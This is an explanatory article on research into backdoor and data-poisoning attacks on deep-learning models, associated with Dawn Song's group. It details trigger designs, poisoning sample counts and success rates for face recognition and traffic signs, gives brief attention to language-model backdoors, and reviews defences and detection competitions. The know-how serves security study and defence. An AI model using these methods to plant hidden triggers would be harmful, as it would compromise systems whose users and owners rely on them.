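# Dawn Song's group on backdoor attacks and data poisoning in deep learning

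## What data poisoning and backdoors are, and what the Berkeley group studied

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by an attacker. The model works as its owners expect on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or altering examples in the model's training data. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on backdoors with students and outside collaborators since 2017, at first in face recognition and later in language models.

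### How a few examples can change a model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "stop sign" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Engineers train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect many inputs, each paired with its correct label, and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier's parameters (millions of numbers, in a deep neural network) until its answers match most of the labels. If training goes well, the classifier also labels new inputs correctly.

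The training procedure uses only those pairs, so a false label shifts the parameters toward a false answer just as a true label shifts them toward a true one. Whoever supplies the examples therefore has some influence over what the model will do, and almost anyone can supply them when a dataset is scraped from the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020), a survey that Song co-wrote, distinguishes outsiders who leave corrupted data online for collection programs to find from those who can send samples directly to the compiler of a dataset, as anyone can by writing to a chatbot that learns from its users.

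Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, give a hypothetical example. An attacker takes a few photographs of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labels them as 60 mph speed limit signs, and adds them to the training data of a self-driving car. Each mislabeled photograph is a poisoning sample. The sticky note is the trigger, and "60 mph limit" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is in view. The car then stops at ordinary stop signs but drives through one with a note on it. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues that produced this effect in practice, when an image classifier labeled a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

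A network learns the note rather than treating a handful of odd photographs as noise because the note reliably predicts the label. In each poisoning sample the rest of the picture contradicts the label, so only the note helps to predict it. The note also looks much the same every time. As Goldblum and colleagues explain, this makes it easy to learn. The clean photographs contain no such notes, so they give the network no evidence against the link between note and label, and a network with millions of parameters can memorise one more pattern without losing the rest.

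Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. The attacker needs both to be high, since a model that does badly on ordinary inputs will fail its first test. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines success as the probability that the model returns the target label on an input built with the trigger, and gives 90% as an example of a high value. The paper calls the trigger a "key", by analogy with the older kind of backdoor, malicious code that lets in anyone who knows a secret password. A poisoned model contains no such code to search for, only parameters from a normal training run.

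Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. Someone with access to the model can plant a backdoor by editing its parameters, and poisoned data can do a lot of damage without a trigger.

### Two attacks that people mistake for backdoors

Most early research on poisoning concerned attackers who wanted the model to work badly. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages already marked as spam or legitimate. The attacker sends spam full of words from normal correspondence. Once the filter trains on those messages, it treats the words as signs of spam and filters out legitimate mail. Users notice this kind of attack quickly, and it tends to require a lot of bad data. Chen and colleagues wrote that earlier studies mostly assumed an attacker who controlled a sizeable part of the training set, such as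 20%. A backdoor attacker can succeed with far less, presumably because the poisoned samples don't have to outweigh the clean ones on ordinary inputs.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a model trained on untampered data and computes a small change to an input that makes the model err, exploiting a weakness the model already had. Chen and colleagues contrasted backdoors with an earlier attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues, which also used glasses. The earlier attack required a specially crafted pair for each person, whereas with a backdoor different people can wear the same shop-bought pair, provided it is the pair the attacker used in the poisoning samples.

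The boundary between backdoors and adversarial examples is not sharp. Guo and colleagues count a triggered image as a special kind of adversarial example in which every input shares the same alteration, and other researchers have found single alterations that fool an untampered model on many images. The two attacks are easier to tell apart by when the attacker acts than by what the altered input looks like. An adversarial example requires access only to the input when the model is used, poisoning a spam filter requires access only to the training data, and a backdoor planted through data requires both. A defender with perfectly clean training data would therefore rule out that kind of backdoor but not adversarial examples.

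### Song's earlier work on hostile training data

Song taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2002 to 2007, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dawn X. Song*, and then moved to Berkeley, where she now co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence. The centre's stated mission is to advance decentralization and "decentralized intelligence" (Berkeley RDI, *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI (DeAI ’25)*), and much of its activity concerns blockchains. Its deputy director still called it "our new Berkeley RDI Center" in an Algorand Foundation announcement in 2022. It almost certainly did not exist in 2017, so the early backdoor work belongs to Song's research group and not to the centre.

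Song's interest in learning from data supplied by an attacker goes back to her work on internet worms. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a network can block it with a signature, a set of byte strings that appear in every copy. Polymorphic worms scramble most of their content on each infection to evade signatures. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song built a system that collected samples of worm traffic and automatically found the strings the samples still had in common.

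In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system, Polygraph. They pointed out that whoever writes the worm also writes the training data. Earlier attacks on Polygraph had relied on getting harmless traffic into the pool of worm samples, but the 2006 attacks worked even when every label was correct.

In one of them, the worm's author puts several hundred meaningless strings into every copy. Because the strings appear in every sample, the system builds a signature that requires all of them. The author then leaves one string out of later copies, which evade the signature until the system has collected a new sample and issued an update. After each update, the author leaves out another string. Newsome and colleagues modelled this with 400 such strings, a million vulnerable machines and a thousand monitored addresses. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines,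 about 0.5%, before a correct signature stopped it. A worm using this attack infected 330,000, or 33%, even though the model favoured the defence by assuming that each new signature reached every machine instantly.

In a simpler variant, the attacker doesn't need to watch for updates. Each copy of the worm includes each meaningless string with probability *p*. The signature includes the strings that, by chance, appear in all *s* samples the system has seen. With 400 strings, the expected number is 400 × *p*ˢ. If *p* = 0.995, about 147 strings enter the signature after 200 samples. The chance that a new copy contains all 147 is roughly 0.48, so the filter still misses about half of all new copies. Tests with a real exploit against a web server agreed with the formula.

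Polygraph could also learn by giving each string a suspicion score and adding up the scores. This version resisted both tricks, but it failed against worms that carried random selections of strings that normally occur together in some legitimate traffic. Legitimate messages with the full set then scored as more suspicious than the worms, so the filter had to either block those messages or let every worm through.

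This closely resembles a backdoor. The learner comes to depend on a feature that the attacker controls and that is not really connected to what the learner is supposed to recognise. The worm's author removes the feature to escape detection, while a backdoor's owner adds it to get in. The attackers' positions differ greatly, though, because the worm's author wrote every example of the worm that the system received, while the attacker Chen and colleagues simulated in 2017 supplied about 50 of some 600,000 images.

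In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) showed that the problem *Paragraph* found extends beyond Polygraph. They adapted results from learning theory to prove lower bounds on the number of mistakes that any pattern-extracting algorithm of this type must make against an adversary, under assumptions common to such systems. They also identified conditions under which the bounds weaken and the approach might still be usable.

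### The backdoor papers and who led them

Five Berkeley researchers wrote the 2017 paper. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (2019), by Du, Jia and Song, also all at Berkeley, studied whether adding enough noise during training to hide the influence of any single example makes poisoning samples easier to spot. Most of the other work was shared with other institutions. For example, the first author of *TABOR*, Guo, was at Pennsylvania State University, and the second was at Berkeley.

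The two universities worked together again on agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Earlier backdoor attacks on such agents assumed an attacker who could change what the agent saw, for instance by drawing a symbol on the screen of an Atari game. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *BACKDOORL*, which studied two-player contests where the opponent triggers the backdoor through its own moves. Across four games, the victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37% when the backdoor was triggered.

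"Dawn Song's group" fairly describes who did the 2017 work, but it fits the later papers on text only loosely because researchers elsewhere led them. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a provable defence for text classifiers, had a first author at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Virginia Tech led *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), on removing backdoors from language models, and Song was one of its six authors. Some of these ties come through former Berkeley colleagues. Bo Li, a co-author in 2017, had moved to Illinois by the time of *TextGuard* and to Chicago by the time of *BEEAR*. Ruoxi Jia, at Berkeley in 2019, was at Virginia Tech in 2024.

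The table takes the first author's institution as the lead.

| Paper | Year | Question | Kind of evidence | Lead institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2017 | Can a few false examples plant a backdoor in a model the attacker knows nothing about? | Attack experiments | UC Berkeley |
| Du and colleagues | 2019 | Does noise during training help to expose poisoning samples? | Theorem and experiments | UC Berkeley |
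| Guo and colleagues | 2019 | Can a user find the trigger in a finished model? | Defence experiments | Penn State |
| Goldblum and colleagues | 2020 | How do the known attacks and defences relate? | Literature survey | University of Maryland |
| Wang and colleagues | 2021 | Can an opponent's moves trigger a backdoor in a game-playing agent? | Attack experiments | UC Berkeley |
| Pei and colleagues | 2023 | Can a text classifier come with a proof of resistance? | Proof and experiments | University of Illinois |
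| Zeng and colleagues | 2024 | Can a defender remove a backdoor from a language model without knowing the trigger? | Defence experiments | Virginia Tech |

### The 2020 survey

By 2020 the literature had grown large enough to need organising. Goldblum and colleagues, nine researchers from Maryland, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Illinois and Berkeley, divided it into attacks on training only, attacks on both training and testing, and defences.

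In a training-only attack the attacker never touches the inputs that the finished model receives. The crudest version flips labels. A subtler one, feature collision, aims at a single image *t* that the attacker wants the model to misread. The attacker starts from a correctly labelled training image *b* of some other class and looks for an altered image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

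‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

*f* is the network's internal representation of an image. The first term moves *x* toward the target *t* in this representation, the second keeps *x* looking like *b* to a person, and β sets the balance between them. The label on *x* still seems right, so a person checking the dataset may well accept it. A network trained on enough such images misclassifies *t*. The practical threat from this attack was less clear. The survey cites a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which many poisoning methods did worse than reported when the victim's network or training settings differed from those in the original experiments.

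Backdoors are the class of attacks that target both training and testing. The attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input at test time, but can then control how the model handles a wide range of inputs, whereas feature collision gives control over only one. Goldblum and colleagues credit Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, both in 2017, with the first successful backdoors in modern deep networks. The attacker trained the model in Gu's work but only added data to the training set in Chen's.

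The same mechanism can be used legitimately to watermark a model. A company trains its model to give preset answers to a few secret inputs, and can later prove theft by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. Methods for removing backdoors can therefore also remove watermarks, and Song co-wrote a 2019 paper on watermark removal. Its method, REFIT, retrains the model while slowing changes to the weights that matter for its main task, so the weights that probably store the watermark change most.

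The survey sorts defences into those that look for poisoned data or poisoned models, those that repair a model after training, and those that change the training so that the poison has little effect. Almost all the testing had been on image classifiers. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer, but according to the survey they were still far from giving meaningful guarantees at realistic scale. Controlled comparisons between methods were also scarce, so a method's success rate in one paper was weak evidence of how it would do against the attacks in another.

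## The 2017 attack experiments on face recognition

By 2017, companies had begun to use face recognition in place of staff badges and boarding passes. That year, Chen and colleagues imagined an attacker who wants a building's camera to mistake them for a coworker with access to more rooms. The attacker works on the team that collects and labels the training photographs, or has compromised someone who does, and can slip in a few more.

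### What the attacker knows

The paper's main claim to novelty was its threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or parameters, has never seen the rest of the training data and can't interfere with the training run. The attacker can only add labelled images, far fewer than the dataset already holds. Chen and colleagues also wanted a trigger that people would overlook in the poisoning samples, and one that would work as a real object in front of a camera.

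To simulate an attacker who doesn't know the victim's training images, the researchers divided their photographs into separate sets for training the model, making poisoning samples and testing. All the photographs came from the same collection, though, with the same cropping and alignment, which a real outsider might have to guess.

### Four ways to make a trigger

In the simplest strategy, the trigger is a single photograph of a face. The attacker makes five copies, adds random noise that changes each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and gives all five the target label. Later the attacker presents another noisy copy of the same photograph.

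The other strategies use a pattern that can go on any face. Blended injection mixes the pattern *k* into the whole of a face image *x*:

α*k* + (1 − α)*x*

The blend ratio α sets how much of the result comes from the pattern. If a pixel has the value 100 in the face and 250 in the pattern, the blended pixel is 103 with α = 0.02, a change too small to notice, and 130 with α = 0.2. The attacker can choose a small α for the poisoning samples, which a person might inspect, and a larger one at test time, because a stronger pattern sets off the backdoor more reliably. Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a cartoon of Hello Kitty and an image of random coloured noise.

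Blending requires control over every pixel the model receives, which a person standing in front of a camera doesn't have. Accessory injection instead pastes a picture of glasses onto the face and leaves the other pixels unchanged, so wearing such glasses should have the same effect. Blended accessory injection combines the two methods by making the glasses faint in the poisoning samples (α = 0.2) and fully visible at test time (α = 1).

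Even when the trigger is faint, each poisoning sample still shows one person's face with another person's name. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Backdoor Learning*, that checking labels against images could expose this kind of attack. Other researchers later developed attacks in which the labels look correct. Checking the labels is harder for faces than for objects such as a dog labelled as a fish, and how well it works depends on who does it, since few people could match a thousand strangers to their names.

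### Results with edited images

The photographs were video frames from a public dataset, YouTube Aligned Face. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They trained a nine-layer network called DeepID from scratch on these images. Without poisoning, its accuracy on clean images was 97.83%. They counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

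The single-photograph attack succeeded in all ten repeats, each with five poisoning samples. The network gave the target label to the chosen photograph and to all 20 fresh noisy copies, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. Five is the smallest number of poisoning samples in the paper, but this is also its least surprising result. A human viewer can't tell the copies from the original, so the test shows that the network memorised one picture, not that it would misidentify the same person in a photograph taken the next day.

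Blended patterns required more samples but could be added to any face. With 115 poisoning samples, random noise blended at a strength of α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test time succeeded on 97.43% of images. The Hello Kitty pattern worked at much lower strengths, 0.02 in training and 0.2 at test time, reaching 83.00% with 115 samples and 99.89% with 577. But people can see Hello Kitty like a watermark at 0.2, a strength at which random noise is hard to spot.

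The attack mostly failed when the pattern was fainter at test time than in training. With random noise at a blend ratio of 0.2 in training and 0.1 at test time, it succeeded on 1.83% of images with 115 poisoned samples and 14.17% with 1,154. Accuracy on clean images began to fall with 1,154 samples, to 95.59% in the worst case.

The paper's best-known figure, a success rate above 90% from around 50 samples, comes from the experiments with glasses. Fifty-seven images with medium-sized purple sunglasses were enough, even when the sunglasses were faint in training. Black-framed reading glasses did about as well when fully visible, but when faint, large frames reached only 7.25% with 57 samples and medium ones 22.13% with 115. Chen and colleagues suggested that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes. Every pair passed 90% by 577 samples, so an attacker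 who wants to hide a thin-framed trigger may need ten times the roughly 50 samples in the best-known result.

They also tried the wrong glasses on the poisoned models, and none of these set off the backdoor.

### How small is 57?

The following arithmetic is not in the paper. With 600,000 images of 1,283 people, the dataset has an average of about 468 images per person. Fifty-seven poisoning samples are less than 0.01% of the dataset, but they all carry one person's label. If that person started with the average number of images, the samples make up about 11% of the 525 images that now have that label.

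The training procedure drew 90 images per person in each epoch, or round of training, to stop people with many images from dominating. On average, about 10 of the target's 90 would be poisoned. Over the 450 epochs, each poisoning sample would be drawn about 77 times. If the target had the minimum of 100 images, more than a third would be poisoned. These estimates are rough because they ignore the images set aside for testing and for making poisoning samples.

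The network saw the trigger with the target label repeatedly, so the attack is less mysterious than the tiny percentage of poisoned images makes it sound. The number of poisoned images matters more to the attacker, who has to get each one past the data team. Whether the number or the percentage determines if an attack succeeds was still an open question in 2025, by then for language models.

### Five people in real glasses

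For the physical test, five friends of the researchers posed at five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, giving 50 photographs with no digital editing. Chen and colleagues left out one person at a time. They trained the network on the other four people's 20 photographs in the same glasses, plus up to 180 edited images, and tested it on the five photographs of the person left out. Because the network had never seen that face in training, any success came from the glasses.

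Two of the five people reached 100% success in sunglasses with 40 poisoning samples, but the other three fell short even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well, as in the digital tests. After 80 samples everyone had reached at least 20%, or one photograph out of five. Chen and colleagues considered this a severe threat because each person had at least one angle that worked. That seems fair if the attacker can try several times, but the result is much weaker than the 90% in the abstract.

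Those figures are for glasses that were faint in the edited images, and fully visible glasses did better. Both versions show that the backdoor can respond to a real object, sometimes at angles where little more than the side of the frame is visible. The faint version worked only when the attacker mixed real photographs of accomplices with the edited ones.

### Three defences that failed

Chen and colleagues first considered counting the images under each label, in case the target had suspiciously many. This fails because the clean dataset already had far more images of some people than of others, so an extra 57 don't stand out.

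They next computed the average of all the training images and removed the 5% farthest from it, about 30,000 images, but none of these were poisoning samples. They ran this test on the single-photograph attack and on faint glasses, both of which produce images that differ little from ordinary faces pixel by pixel. The filter might have caught more samples if the trigger had been more conspicuous.

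The third defence was a large supply of clean data. VGG-Face is a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers fixed and trained only the last layer on the poisoned dataset. The table compares the two networks by number of poisoning samples and success rate, with the same triggers and blend ratios.

| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
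|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 samples, 100% | 5 samples, 100% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 115 samples, 97.43% | 11 samples, 99.86% |
| Hello Kitty over the whole image | 230 samples, 95.70% | 1,154 samples, 92.70% |
| Purple sunglasses, fully visible | 57 samples, about 90% | 230 samples, 93.13% |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 samples, above 90% | 1,154 samples, 95.12% |

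Clean pretraining made the sunglasses and Hello Kitty harder to plant but random noise much easier. Perhaps layers trained only on faces respond to noise in an unusual way that the last layer can easily detect. Pretraining gave no consistent protection against the real glasses either. One person in reading glasses reached 100% on VGG-Face with 20 poisoning samples, though 200 had not been enough on DeepID.

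These were simple defences, and some later ones did work against this attack. The attack results are also limited to one dataset and two networks, all in face recognition. Chen and colleagues wrote that their strategies also apply to other kinds of model, but left that for others to test.

### BadNets, the other 2017 attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) at New York University had published a similar idea in *BadNets* about four months earlier, in August. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. The attacker runs the training and may change its settings or even set the network's parameters by hand. The customer can check the network only on ordinary inputs.

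They began with handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner as the trigger. The network gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of triggered digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For the stop-sign attack described earlier, they pasted pictures of stickers onto photographs of road signs. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network also misclassified, with 95% confidence, a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. The Berkeley physical test was small but more thorough, since this one used a single photograph.

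The two attacks differ less than their threat models do. Like Song's group, Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training data, though in some cases they also adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. They reported success with 10% of the digit images poisoned, but their attacker controlled the whole training run and had little reason to poison fewer.

The Berkeley group asked whether clean pretraining protects a network from later poisoning, while Gu and colleagues asked whether a backdoor survives when a customer retrains the network on clean data for a new task. Gu's group took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its later layers on Swedish signs. The backdoor no longer led to a particular answer, but the trigger still reduced accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%.

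### From attack to benchmark

Other surveys, like that of Goldblum and colleagues, treat both papers as founding work. Li and colleagues credit BadNets with opening the field, and they credit Chen and colleagues with being the first to discuss invisible triggers and to explore physical ones. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) date the rapid growth of backdoor attacks to these two papers and a third from 2017, and use the Hello Kitty blend to illustrate one type of trigger. They also write that the attacker in the Berkeley paper has access to the training data and the model, but the paper's threat model gives the attacker access to neither.

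The blended trigger became a standard test. The best evidence that it works beyond faces comes from *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks, including this one, and 32 defences. It scores each defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate, with a deduction for lost clean accuracy. In the main comparison, with 5% of the training data poisoned, most defences easily removed the small-patch trigger from BadNets, but most did poorly against the blended trigger on all four image datasets. Wu and colleagues call it "still a strong baseline".

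Wu and colleagues also measured how fast a network learns poisoned examples. The network usually learned blended examples faster than clean ones, but learned those with the small patch more slowly. The researchers suspect the patch is too small to survive the random alterations that engineers make to images during training. This fits the 2017 comparison between sunglasses and thin frames, where the trigger that covered more of the face was easier to plant.

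The benchmark reproduces the 2017 attack's trigger more faithfully than its threat model. In the benchmark, the attacker alters randomly chosen images in the victim's own dataset, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of it. For a dataset of 50,000 images, the lowest rate gives 50 poisoning samples, close to the number used in 2017, but the main comparison uses 2,500. A good score there is weak evidence that a defence would catch a few dozen images from an outsider.

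The paper has also influenced work on text. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) list it among the seminal papers on image classifiers and trace the current terminology for poisoning language models to that literature. They cite it as one of several, so this is evidence of the literature's collective influence more than of a direct influence from the Berkeley experiments.

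### Later tests with physical objects

The fullest follow-up on faces was *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues at the University of Chicago. They described the 2017 physical results as mixed and based on few images. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects such as sunglasses, stickers and a bandana. When a quarter of the training data was poisoned, attacks using six of the seven objects succeeded at least 98% of the time on one network and at least 81% on two others.

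Earrings were the exception, with a 69% success rate on the first network. Chen and colleagues had named earrings as a possible accessory but did not test them. Wenger and colleagues traced the lower rate to the earrings' position. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success rose to 99%, and when they moved sunglasses off the face, success fell from 99% to 81%. Face recognition networks rely most on the middle of the face, so a trigger has to be there to work well.

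Their attack required 15% to 25% of the training data to be poisoned, compared with less than 0.01% in the Berkeley work. The percentage was much higher because they had only about 430 clean training photographs. It corresponds to roughly 75 to 140 poisoning samples, which is close to the numbers in the 2017 physical test.

Wenger and colleagues also made one part of the attack easier by training models on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas. Real sunglasses and bandanas then set off the backdoor about as often as edited ones. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks* had required some real photographs in the training data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) cites a similar finding for traffic cones and object detectors, which are models that locate things in a scene.

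Results on object detectors suggest why the 2017 outcomes varied widely from person to person. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), triggers with a fixed pattern became much less reliable as the camera's angle and distance changed. A real basketball kept working as a trigger after the researchers trained the detector on many slightly different edited versions of the trigger. Chen and colleagues had pasted the same picture of the glasses onto every edited face, so their training data contained little of that variation outside the 20 real photographs. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) reports success rates of about 100% in most scenes for natural objects that hide things from a detector, tested on 11,800 video frames that included long distances and extreme angles.

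Wenger and colleagues also tested four defences developed against digital patterns, and all of them missed many physical triggers. One found only about 40% of the poisoning samples, and retraining the model without them lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) searches a collection of common face accessories for any that set off a backdoor.

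## Defences for classifiers, tested and proved

Chen and colleagues tried three simple defences in 2017 and none worked, but researchers outside the group found that the sunglasses attack was easy to undo. About five months later, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), two of whom had also written *BadNets*, rebuilt the attack in *Fine-Pruning*, using the same type of network and photographs of the same 1,283 people. They put the sunglasses on 180 people's faces, gave those images the target label, and got a network with 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. When they trained it a little longer on clean photographs, the attack success rate fell to 0% and clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%.

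### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

That extra training, called fine-tuning, worked much less well on the two other attacks that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, so they added a step before it called pruning. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activity, and deletes the least active neurons until accuracy on clean inputs starts to drop. This often removes the backdoor, because backdoors tend to use neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence.

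| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, sticky note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean inputs may never activate the backdoor's neurons. This is why pruning helps, and also why fine-tuning alone can fail, since training on clean inputs then hardly changes those neurons. The traffic-sign result looks poor partly because that attacker would accept any wrong answer, which is easier to get than a particular one.

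Pretraining on clean data had given no consistent protection in 2017, but in that work the network was trained on the clean data first and the poisoned data last. *Fine-Pruning* reversed the order, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

The defender needs clean data and the skill to train a network, though the training took only minutes. Pruning alone failed against an attacker who had planned for it. The two steps together worked better, with attack success rates of 0% on faces and speech and 36.6% on traffic signs, but Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not guarantee that the defence would stop every attack.

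### Reconstructing the trigger

Fine-pruning alters a model whether or not it has a backdoor. Guo and colleagues designed TABOR to determine whether a model has a backdoor and, if so, what the trigger looks like. It is meant for a customer who has the finished model and some clean test images, but none of the training data.

TABOR builds on Neural Cleanse, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Both search for a patch that makes the model give a chosen label to any image. The patch consists of a mask *M*, which is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and a colour pattern Δ. Pasting it onto an image *x* gives

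*x*′ = *x* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + Δ ⊙ *M*

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The program adjusts *M* and Δ until the model gives the chosen label to *x*′ as reliably as possible, and then repeats the search for every other label. In a clean model, it should take a large patch to turn every sign into a speed limit sign. In a backdoored model, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label whose patch is unusually small compared with the rest.

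The search always finds a candidate trigger, because networks also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Guo and colleagues found that many of the false triggers were huge, scattered across the image, or on top of the traffic sign. TABOR adds penalties for size and scatter. A third penalty applies if the model can't recognise the image with the patched area blanked out, since hiding the sign would confuse any model. A fourth applies if the patch can't produce the label without the rest of the image, which helps to trim pixels that don't belong to the trigger. For the final comparison between labels, TABOR replaces patch size with a new score based on the same ideas.

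Guo and colleagues tested both methods on 40 backdoored models, varying the trigger's size, its shape and the corner of the image where it appeared. Half the models recognised German traffic signs and the other half photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They reported that TABOR detected the backdoor in every setting, while Neural Cleanse often missed it. They also measured how well each reconstructed trigger overlapped the real one, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The averages below, each over ten models, are calculated from their results for individual models, with one apparent misprint corrected.

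| Images | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | White square | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Traffic signs | Firefox logo | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | Black square | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet | Firefox logo | 0.09 | 0.21 |

TABOR was clearly better, but on larger images with a more complicated trigger it recovered little of the trigger's actual shape. The experiments also provide almost no evidence of how often it raises false alarms, because the main comparison included only one clean model for each dataset. TABOR flagged neither clean model, while Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged the traffic-sign one. In backdoored models, TABOR typically also reported backdoors for labels the attacker hadn't used. Guo and colleagues considered this harmless, since the customer would repair the model anyway.

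A bigger limitation is that TABOR assumes the trigger is a simple shape in the corner of the image. The triggers in Song's 2017 paper don't fit. Sunglasses cover the eyes and the Hello Kitty pattern covers the whole picture, so the penalties that help TABOR ignore false triggers would also apply to both.

### Detection as a competition

Song also helped organise a much larger test of detection methods at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the main track, which used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The triggers were small patches, as in *BadNets*, or faint patterns over the whole image, as in the 2017 blended attack. The organisers made the backdoors harder to detect than the standard kind, as attackers can.

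They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50%. Neural Cleanse, the best of the existing methods they tried, scored 73.7%, and the winning team scored 99.98%. A final round used networks made with a method that another team had developed to evade detection. Existing detectors scored between 49% and 60% on these, and the two best teams scored 100%.

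The winners of the main track calculated simple statistics from each layer's parameters and trained a small model on them to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. This method worked well on three of the four image datasets, and the winners also used trigger reconstruction. Mazeika and colleagues took the success of the parameter statistics as good news for defenders, because it suggests that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving traces in the parameters.

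The result is less encouraging for someone who has downloaded a single model. The contestants had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, made in the same way as those in the test, while a real defender rarely has examples of the attacker's earlier work. Most winning entries also used different methods for different datasets. The field was small, with at most 18 teams in the detection task, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later competition.

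Locating the trigger was much harder than detecting that a network had one. In a separate track, contestants had to mark where the trigger patch was. Their score was the area where their answer overlapped the true patch, divided by the total area the two covered. The best team scored 28.4%, against 6.6% for Neural Cleanse. TABOR also had low overlap scores on ImageNet, although the measures differ.

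### Limiting what one example can teach

A defender who controls training can try to stop a backdoor from forming. Du and colleagues did this with differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether any one person's record is in a dataset.

At each step of ordinary training, the program takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, meaning the change to the parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters by the average of these gradients. Differentially private training first clips any gradient that exceeds a set length, shrinking it to that length, and then adds random noise to the sum. Goldblum and colleagues cite a finding by Hong and colleagues that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and gradients that point in different directions. Clipping limits the difference in length, while the added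 noise obscures the difference in direction.

If the model has learned little from the poisoning samples, it should still get them wrong. The defender can therefore rank the training data by loss, a measure of how badly the model does on each example, and inspect the examples with the highest loss. Without private training, this method works worst against the most successful backdoors, because a model that has fully learned a backdoor has a low loss on the poisoning samples.

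Du and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They reversed four pixels in the corner of some images and changed those images' labels to the next digit. The table gives their results with 1% of the images poisoned. The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every poisoned image ranks above every clean one and about 1 for a random ranking.

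| Training | Attack success rate | Detection score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.12% | 27.02 | 98.95% |
| Clipping, no noise | 0.35% | 92.11 | 97.84% |
| Clipping and a little noise (σ = 0.05) | 0.37% | 95.11 | 97.80% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from clipping. But clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, so the experiment is weak evidence that differential privacy itself stops backdoors. Noise mattered more in another of the paper's experiments, in which the researchers hid images of letters among the digits. When letters made up 10% of the dataset, the detection score was 72 with ordinary training, 78 with clipping and 97 with heavy noise.

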